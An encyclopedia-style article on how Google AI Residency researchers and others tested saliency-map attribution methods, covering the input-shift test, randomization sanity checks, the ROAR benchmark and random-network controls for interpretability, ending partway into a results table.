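# Google AI Residency alumni and the testing of neural network explanations

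## The residency, attribution methods and the first test on shifted inputs

The Google AI Residency, originally called the Google Brain Residency, was a one-year research training programme at Google. Between 2017 and 2019, some of its members and recent graduates wrote papers on attribution methods, which score how important each part of an input is to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and a saliency map displays their scores over the image. If a network classifies a scan as showing a tumour, a doctor might use the map to check whether the network is responding to the tumour or to something else in the scan. The residents asked whether the maps are reliable enough for that use, and devised tests for attribution methods. The main figures are Julius Adebayo, Sara Hooker and Pieter-Jan Kindermans.

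### The residency

Google announced the programme in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes residents ranging from new graduates with bachelor's degrees to people with doctorates or years in industry, all working for twelve months with mentors at Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team. Google (2018) counted 27 residents in the 2016 class, and *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) puts the 2017 class at 35. Residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes, and a short project. They could then pick longer projects from a list or propose their own, according to Google's page for applicants.

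That page already uses the new name, which Google adopted as it opened the programme to research groups outside Google Brain. Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, counted nearly 100 residents from nine locations and announced that later residents could stay for up to 18 months. In November 2019, Google was inviting applications for a fifth cohort to start in 2020 (Google, 2019).

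The earliest of the tests is in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). According to a footnote, its first three authors, Kindermans, Hooker and Adebayo, did the work as part of the residency. The applicants' page also profiles Hooker as a current resident. In a December 2017 interview with Google, Adebayo, then a resident, said that he had come to deep learning as a sceptic and was assessing explanation methods for neural networks. The randomization tests, which compare explanations of trained and randomized networks, appeared the following year in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Its second author, Justin Gilmer, belonged to the 2016 class, and Dean and Phillips mark him as a resident with an asterisk in their list of papers.

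Been Kim is a co-author of all the main papers, including the one that introduced ROAR, a benchmark that deletes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the model. She was a Google Brain researcher, not a resident, so the footnote in the 2017 paper does not apply to her.

### The basic attribution methods

Let S(x) be a trained network's score for one class, say "cat", on an input x with values x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest attribution method is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. The first saliency maps for deep networks showed the absolute value of this gradient. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that such maps can look quite noisy, and several later methods began as attempts to reduce the noise.

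One of these is gradient times input:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the output, so each product is what that input value contributes, but in a deep network they don't always add up this way. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Above x = 1, the output stays at 1, so the gradient is zero. At x = 2, both the gradient and gradient times input therefore give the input no credit, although the output would drop to 0 if the input did.

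Integrated Gradients deals with this problem, which goes by the name of saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The method averages the gradients on the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

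In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. At each ReLU an ordinary gradient signal g survives if the ReLU's input z was positive on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation also requires g itself to be positive, so the signal that continues is

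g × 1[z > 0] × 1[g > 0]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The resulting pictures are crisp, which helped to make the method popular.

GradCAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, or feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, each of which responds to some pattern. GradCAM gives every feature map a weight cₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the positions in the grid, and combines them as

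ReLU(Σₖ cₖAᵏ)

Stretching this to the size of the image shows roughly which region raised the score. SmoothGrad can be applied on top of any of the other methods. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes a map A each time and averages the maps, (1/n) Σ A(x + noise).

These methods often give quite different maps for the same image, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues point out that establishing one would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision, which is what the methods are meant to provide. Viewers cannot tell by eye which map is right either, because a map that neatly outlines a cat looks convincing whether or not the network relied on the outline.

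Researchers therefore turned to properties that any sound explanation should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed implementation invariance, which says that if two networks give the same output for every input, their explanations should match, however different the networks are inside. The residents' first test adds a requirement of the same kind. Kindermans had also been working on another way to deal with the lack of known correct explanations, by studying a model so simple that anyone can work out the right explanation by hand.

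### A linear model whose weights do not point at the signal

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, generate data with two input values from the rule

x = y × (1, 0) + ε × (1, 1)

Here the model has to recover y, a number between −1 and 1 that enters only the first input. The random number ε is a distractor that enters both inputs equally. Linear regression finds the weights w = (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = (y + ε) − ε = y. The second input contains nothing about y, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first one's because the model uses it to subtract the noise.

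If the distractor's direction changes to (1, 2), the weights must become (1, −½), although the signal has not moved. The direction of the weights thus depends largely on the distractor the model must cancel, and the weights alone do not reveal the signal's direction. This matters for attribution because the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector. Guided Backpropagation gives the same vector, since it differs from the gradient only at ReLUs and a linear model has none. Gradient times input does little better. With the original distractor, y = 1 and ε = 0.5 give the input (1.5, 0.5) and the scores (1.5, −0.5), whereas the signal contributes (1, 0).

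To fix this, Kindermans and colleagues learn the signal's direction from data, using the covariance between each input and the output. In the example, only the first input covaries with y, so the estimate is (1, 0), which is correct. PatternNet applies this method to each neuron to show the signal in a deep network, and PatternAttribution multiplies the learned direction by the weights to divide the output among the inputs. For the neurons of VGG16, a standard image classifier, the learned directions captured more of the relevant information than the weight vectors did. Kindermans and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks, too, use much of their weights to cancel distractors. This is fair evidence, but they designed their estimators to do well on the same measure they used for the comparison.

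Changing x₂ changes the output, so the second input does matter to the model, and (1, −1) is a wrong explanation only for a reader who wants to know where the information about y is. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) takes up the argument that people usually understand "this feature is important" to mean that the feature has a statistical link with the thing predicted. Statisticians call an input like x₂, which has no such link but improves the prediction, a suppressor variable. The paper derives formulas for popular methods on a two-input problem and finds that several cannot give the suppressor a score of zero. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not generally fix this.

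*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already turned the idea into a benchmark. It defines importance as statistical dependence on the target, generates linear data in which that dependence is known, and reports poor results for many popular methods. The problem also occurs in non-linear models. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the label is the sign of the product of two hidden signals, and a third input, x₃, contains only noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and a linear approximation around almost any input gives x₃ some weight.

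All of this work depends on accepting the definition. An engineer who wants to know what would change a network's output has good reason to want the −1 in the map, but the −1 would mislead someone using the map to find which part of a scan shows the disease.

### The shift test

The test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* avoids that dispute, because it needs no view about which inputs are truly important. It needs only two networks that do the same thing. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where b is its bias, a constant that training sets along with the weights. Add the same vector m to every input in the dataset, and subtract w·m from the bias. The neuron now computes

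w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The first layer passes on exactly the same numbers as before, and so does every later layer, so the predictions do not change. The weights also stay the same. Such shifts are ordinary, since one programmer may store a pixel's brightness as a number between 0 and 1 and another as a number between −1 and 0. Kindermans and colleagues require an explanation to be as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is, which they call input invariance. Since the shift does not change the model's predictions, it should not change the explanation either.

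A single neuron can show how gradient times input fails. Suppose its weights are (2, 1), its input is (1, 0) and its bias is 0. The output is 2, and gradient times input gives (2, 0), which assigns all the credit to the first input. If both inputs are shifted by −1 and the bias is raised to 3 to compensate, the input becomes (0, −1) and the output is still 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input is now (0, −1). The first input gets no credit, and the second, which was 0 before the shift, seems to lower the output.

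The experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and trained for ten passes through the data with pixel values between 0 and 1. The second was a copy with its biases altered to suit pixel values between −1 and 0. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. This is below the best results on MNIST, but the comparison does not require top accuracy because the algebra holds for any network whose first layer has weights and biases of this form.

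The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for the two networks because they depend on weights that had not changed. Gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, but it passed with a black baseline, meaning the lowest pixel value in the dataset after the shift. In the one-neuron example, the black baseline moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), the difference between input and baseline stays at (1, 0), and the attribution stays at (2, 0).

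The paper also tested Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes credit back from the output layer by layer, measuring each neuron's inputs from a reference called the root point. With zero as the root point, it is equivalent to an older method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and it failed. It passed with the root point that PatternAttribution learns, because PatternAttribution relies on covariances, which do not change when a constant is added to a variable. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was applied to.

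A black baseline works only if the shift is the same at every pixel. The next version of the test added a faint checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. The baseline uses the lowest pixel value everywhere, so it remained uniform, and the difference between input and baseline contained the checkerboard. The pattern then appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps as if the network had used it to recognise the digit.

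For a third version Kindermans and colleagues worked backwards from the explanation they wanted. They drew a cat, took it as the desired map ŝ for one chosen digit x, and solved for the shift:

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x

Adding this m to x and multiplying the sum by the gradient gives ŝ, the cat image. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the digit remained visible. The network classified the digit as before, but the maps showed a cat.

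| Method | Shift of −1 at every pixel | Checkerboard or cat shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same map | map changes |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | map changes | map changes |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

Anyone who saw the cat would know something was wrong. Kindermans and colleagues were more worried about audio and text, where people cannot check an explanation at a glance and could miss a false one.

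### Should the baseline move with the data?

A defender of Integrated Gradients can answer the checkerboard example by shifting the baseline too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan ask for a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, and they suggest black for object recognition because a black image contains no objects. Once every image in the dataset has a checkerboard added to it, the image with no signal is the checkerboard, so black is the wrong baseline. If x′ is replaced by x′ + m, the difference between input and baseline is the same as before the shift, and so are the gradients on the path between them. The two maps then agree exactly for the checkerboard, the cat and any other constant shift.

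The failed maps were also calculated correctly. In the one-neuron example, the zero baseline gives an output of 0 in the first network and 3 in the second. The attributions (2, 0) and (0, −1) add up to 2 − 0 and 2 − 3, so each correctly divides up a different quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that the score differences these methods divide up are undefined until someone picks a baseline.

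Kindermans and colleagues partly answer this objection. They recalculate their black baseline after the shift, so it already moves with the data when the shift is uniform. They add that normalizing the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods. But they argue that both remedies require already knowing the transformation, and that there is no general rule for choosing a safe baseline. This seems right as a criticism of practice. The objection successfully defends the mathematics of Integrated Gradients, but a user who receives data that someone else has processed, and who keeps the software's default setting, gets no warning that the map depends on how the pixels were encoded. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* finds that zero is still the default baseline in many implementations and calls it "often pathological".

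A baseline can distort attributions even when the inputs aren't shifted. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a classifier of skin lesions for which black is a poor baseline, because melanomas are dark. Where the lesion is nearly black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero, so the formula gives almost no importance to the part of the picture that a dermatologist would examine first. Any single fixed baseline image has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) therefore proposes expected gradients, which uses many images from the dataset as baselines and averages the results. This method also passes the shift test, because baselines drawn from shifted data are shifted too.

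Averages also cause problems, because the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image that does not resemble a typical photograph.

### Other changes that leave the predictions alone

The gradient did well on the shift test largely because of the transformation chosen. Suppose we double the first input in the one-neuron example and halve its weight, instead of shifting the inputs. The input goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the weights go from (2, 1) to (1, 1), and the output is still 2. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1), while gradient times input stays at (2, 0). Under rescaling, then, gradient times input passes and the gradient fails, the reverse of the shift test. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that passed did so because the weights were identical, and they claim only to have found one harmless transformation that disrupts many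 explanations. Nielsen and colleagues nevertheless list input invariance among the general requirements for attribution methods, with a constant shift as their example.

The gradient also fails when the harmless change is made at the network's output. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that converts the class scores into probabilities and depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same quantity to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if that quantity depends on the input, it can change the gradient of each score to almost anything. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own, though a large share of saliency work uses it.

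*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made GradCAM produce a wrong heatmap for a picture of a soccer ball without changing the network's output probabilities. It did this by adding the same quantity, which depended on the units in one corner of the final pooling layer, to every pre-softmax score. A straightforward defence is to compute the heatmap from the probabilities, since the added quantity cancels out of them.

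*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) replaces the single example with a measurement. It takes a network whose output stays the same under a family of transformations, called its symmetries, and measures how far an explanation departs from the behaviour those symmetries require. Depending on its type, the explanation should either stay the same or change in the same way as the input. This covers many more transformations than a constant shift, but it applies to symmetries the network already has, whereas Kindermans and colleagues created theirs by adjusting the biases.

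Even a method that passed every test of this kind might reveal nothing about the network. A method that returned the same fixed picture for every model would pass the shift test. So would one that only traced the edges in an image, as long as it ignored the added constant. Guided Backpropagation passed, and its pictures look much like edge drawings.

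## Testing explanations on randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which came out in October 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of a trained network with those of a network that had randomized weights or had been trained on randomized labels. They wanted to find methods that produce the same map regardless of what the network has learned. If the maps look alike, the method cannot help with tasks that depend on what the network learned, such as debugging. Adebayo did the work during the residency, according to a footnote in the paper.

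### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. They began at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down towards the input, computing new maps after each step. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see how much the map depends on that layer. Their main network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

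In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorizing the training images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, it contains no information about how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain the real diagnosis.

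They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One keeps the signs of the scores, and the other uses absolute values, which treat strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two images in brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the direction of the edges in each part of a picture.

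The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. On Inception v3, the maps from the two failing methods hardly changed, however many layers were random. Similarly, for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps, but most of the digit still received positive scores, so a viewer could easily have accepted the maps as explanations.

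Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the maps also stayed similar to the originals by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the measure, since its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed.

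### How an untrained network can produce an edge drawing

Multiplication by the input is part of the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image, pixel by pixel, by random numbers instead of a gradient. The image's structure dominated the product, especially for sparse images like MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero and stay zero when multiplied.

The same thing happens in a linear model, f(x) = w·x. The gradient is w, so random weights give white noise. Integrated Gradients gives (x − x′)w, multiplied value by value, which is a noisy copy of the input if the baseline x′ is black. The paper mistakenly prints this result as (x − x′)w/2. The gradient is w at every point on the path, so its average is also w, and the extra ½ would make the scores add up to only half the change in the output. The error does not affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the picture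 the same.

Multiplication by the input cannot be the whole explanation, because Guided Backpropagation does not use it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform region, the neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

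A one-dimensional version shows this with numbers. Take a row of pixels with a dark half and a bright half,

1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3

and an arbitrary filter that multiplies the left neighbour by 0.6, the pixel itself by 0.5 and the right neighbour by −1. If the row continues in the same way on both sides, the filter gives a positive result everywhere except at the two positions next to the edge, where the ReLU switches off. The gradients are then

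0.1, 0.1, −0.5, −1, 0.6, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1

The edge stands out even though the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks. In their example, the plain gradient also acts as an edge detector, yet it passed the tests on deep networks, so the example doesn't explain why some methods passed and others failed. For Guided Backpropagation, they cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs the input and is unaffected by random changes to the weights.

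### The dispute over signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues reported signed and unsigned correlations side by side because of an earlier criticism. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had claimed more broadly that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation.

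Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to the workshop paper in June 2018 with *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They attributed the paper's result to two choices in the measurement, one of which was to count black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation of more than 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero.

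When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Some correlation remained because both maps include the image's brightness as a factor. To find the level expected by chance, they multiplied images by random vectors and compared the results, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The maps from the trained and randomized networks were therefore no more alike than expected by chance.

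The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and they did not claim to show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues answered them directly in the October paper. They now reported the signed correlation, which confirmed the drop to zero. But Integrated Gradients maps for ImageNet photographs still resembled the original maps by SSIM and HOG, even when these were computed without taking absolute values. The experiment with random numbers in place of the gradient showed why. They dropped the claim that explanations in general lack sensitivity, since the gradient and GradCAM had passed.

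By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Sundararajan and Taly were right that Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights, and a program that uses the signed scores would register the difference. But they acknowledged that people who work with images look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that the picture can still look convincing after randomization has erased what the network learned.

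Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, later isolated the effect of the multiplication by computing Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (x − x′). Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, and SSIM was almost half as high. They then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Here both versions changed when they randomized the weights, so the failure of Integrated Gradients is largely limited to images. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern, and the word's score is the sum over that list, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

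### Verdicts that change with the task and the network

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network relies on it and a random network also responds to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar saliency maps from the two networks may therefore reflect the choice of task and provide no evidence about the method. ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since many of its photographs show one centred object.

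They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and giving a different map for the random one.

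This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph and an ordinary classifier. If an untrained network would have given the same map, the map is no evidence of what the network learned in training, even if it is correct. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

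The network's architecture matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the change in the maps by eye on 15 detections, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, but Guided Backpropagation scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. It did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is just the gradient there.

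### Noise and the limits of ranking

Some researchers used the tests to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change in the map means a better explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that this ranking conflicts with the results of another kind of test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred ones and measured how far the network's prediction fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

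One reason for the conflict is that noise scores well. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero and they pass with top marks, although neither explains anything. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the gradient an advantage unrelated to how well it explains the network.

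The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to keep contributing more than weak ones. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that a group of weak activations contributes more than a group of strong ones to a neuron with random weights. It is about 3% when the groups are the same size and the strong activations are ten times as large. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much either.

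This is a strong argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it does not fully defend Guided Backpropagation. In the X-ray example, every layer was random, including the lowest, and the map still looked the same. Binder and colleagues accept the basic requirement that randomizing a model should affect its explanation. They want methods to simply pass or fail the test, with no comparison among those that pass.

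Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their Smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and it randomizes from the bottom up. With less noise in the maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. Their Efficient version does not compare maps directly. It computes the entropy ξ of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range, and measures the relative increase after full randomization:

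(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

This measure is based on the idea that a random network should produce a less orderly explanation than a trained one. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Every method showed some change, so all of them passed when the measure was treated as a yes-or-no test, though such a test is easy to pass.

The repaired tests also have problems. Hedström and colleagues included a method that assigns scores at random, which should always come last, but in some settings it ranked above GradCAM or SmoothGrad. They also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether the results held steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The new versions generally did better than the original, but no average exceeded 0.74. A ranking from any of these tests is weak grounds for choosing one method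 over another.

### Random networks as controls for language models

Researchers who study language models have since adopted the same control. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit represents one recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models.

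Heap and colleagues graded the units by a common automatic procedure. A second language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a description of what the unit responds to. It then reads passages with certain words marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those words activate the unit. A high score means that the description fits. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual representation, and the scores fell to about chance.

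Units in the random models responded to recognisable but simple things, and many were active only on one or a few words or word fragments. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, but the standard score does not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it. This resembles the edge drawings in the image tests, where structure in the input also passed through untrained layers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not prove that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that they find nothing in trained models.

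*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and this standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. In a similar demonstration in the paper, some activation patterns in a BERT model with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

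A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but it does not help when an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network, since even random layers pass on information about the words. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized networks and accepting a finding only if the trained network's result differs clearly from theirs. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Other controls keep more of the trained model, such as by randomizing a single block or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

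*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disputes the idea that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have added case by case. It also treats the comparison with random networks as a weak test. Suppose a trained network has two pathways, each sufficient to produce the answer. One researcher may identify the first as the mechanism and another the second, and both explanations can differ clearly from anything found in a random network. Researchers need further experiments on the trained network to choose between them.

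## Removing the important pixels and retraining

Randomization tests can show that a saliency map does not depend on what a network has learned, but not that the highlighted pixels are the ones the network needs. A more direct test is to delete those pixels and measure how far the accuracy falls, much as Binder and colleagues did with blurred patches. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argued that such tests cannot separate two causes of the fall. They proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) and published the final version of the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

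Hooker developed ROAR during her residency. According to a footnote in the 2018 version, she and Kindermans did the work as part of the programme. TWIML's podcast episode about the paper, *Evaluating Model Explainability Methods with Sara Hooker*, introduces her as an AI Resident.

### Lost information or strange pictures

A deleted pixel still needs some value, usually a constant such as grey. A photograph full of grey specks is unlike the network's training images, so the network may misclassify it even if enough information is left to identify what it shows. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there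 but the original network could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial example in which they knew the right ranking. Each data point has 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random. The label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The vectors a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features contain anything about the label. The distractor η enters all 16. The best ranking puts the four informative features first, and the worst puts them last.

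Without retraining, even the worst ranking looks good, because accuracy drops quickly as the uninformative features are removed. A three-feature example shows why. Let x₁ = 0.1z + η, x₂ = −0.1z + η and x₃ = η, and suppose a model has learned to compute 10(x₁ − x₃), which equals z. A bad ranking puts x₃ first, so x₃ is set to its mean of zero. The model now computes 10x₁ = z + 10η, which is mostly noise, so x₃ appears vital. A retrained model can switch to 5(x₁ − x₂), which also equals z, and loses no accuracy. In the 16-feature version, retraining likewise shows that the worst ranking is bad, because accuracy stays high until the 12 uninformative features are gone.

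### The procedure and its results

ROAR starts with a trained network and an attribution method, which ranks the pixels of every training and test image. Hooker and colleagues replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average value of their colour channel. They then trained a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measured its accuracy on the modified test images, repeating the training five times. A better ranking should result in lower accuracy.

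They compared the methods with two rankings that ignore the network. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, a simple formula for detecting edges. In total they evaluated 18 estimators on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top pixels and deleting the rest. The two tests together required 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

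The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation mostly did no better than random removal, and often did worse. Guided Backpropagation was slightly ahead on Birdsnap and Food 101 with 10% of pixels removed, but not with 90% removed. The Sobel filter, which does not use the network, did as well as these methods or better. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, did not help. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, compared with 66.65% on intact images.

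Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better. If A is the map of one noisy copy and Ā the average of n such maps, they are

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) Σ A²

VarGrad = (1/n) Σ (A − Ā)²

VarGrad, the variance of the maps, comes from the 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. SmoothGrad-Squared was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code, although the original publication did not describe it. The two differ only by the square of the average map, so they are nearly equal where that average is close to zero. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies for each.

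| Pixels removed | ImageNet accuracy | Birdsnap accuracy |
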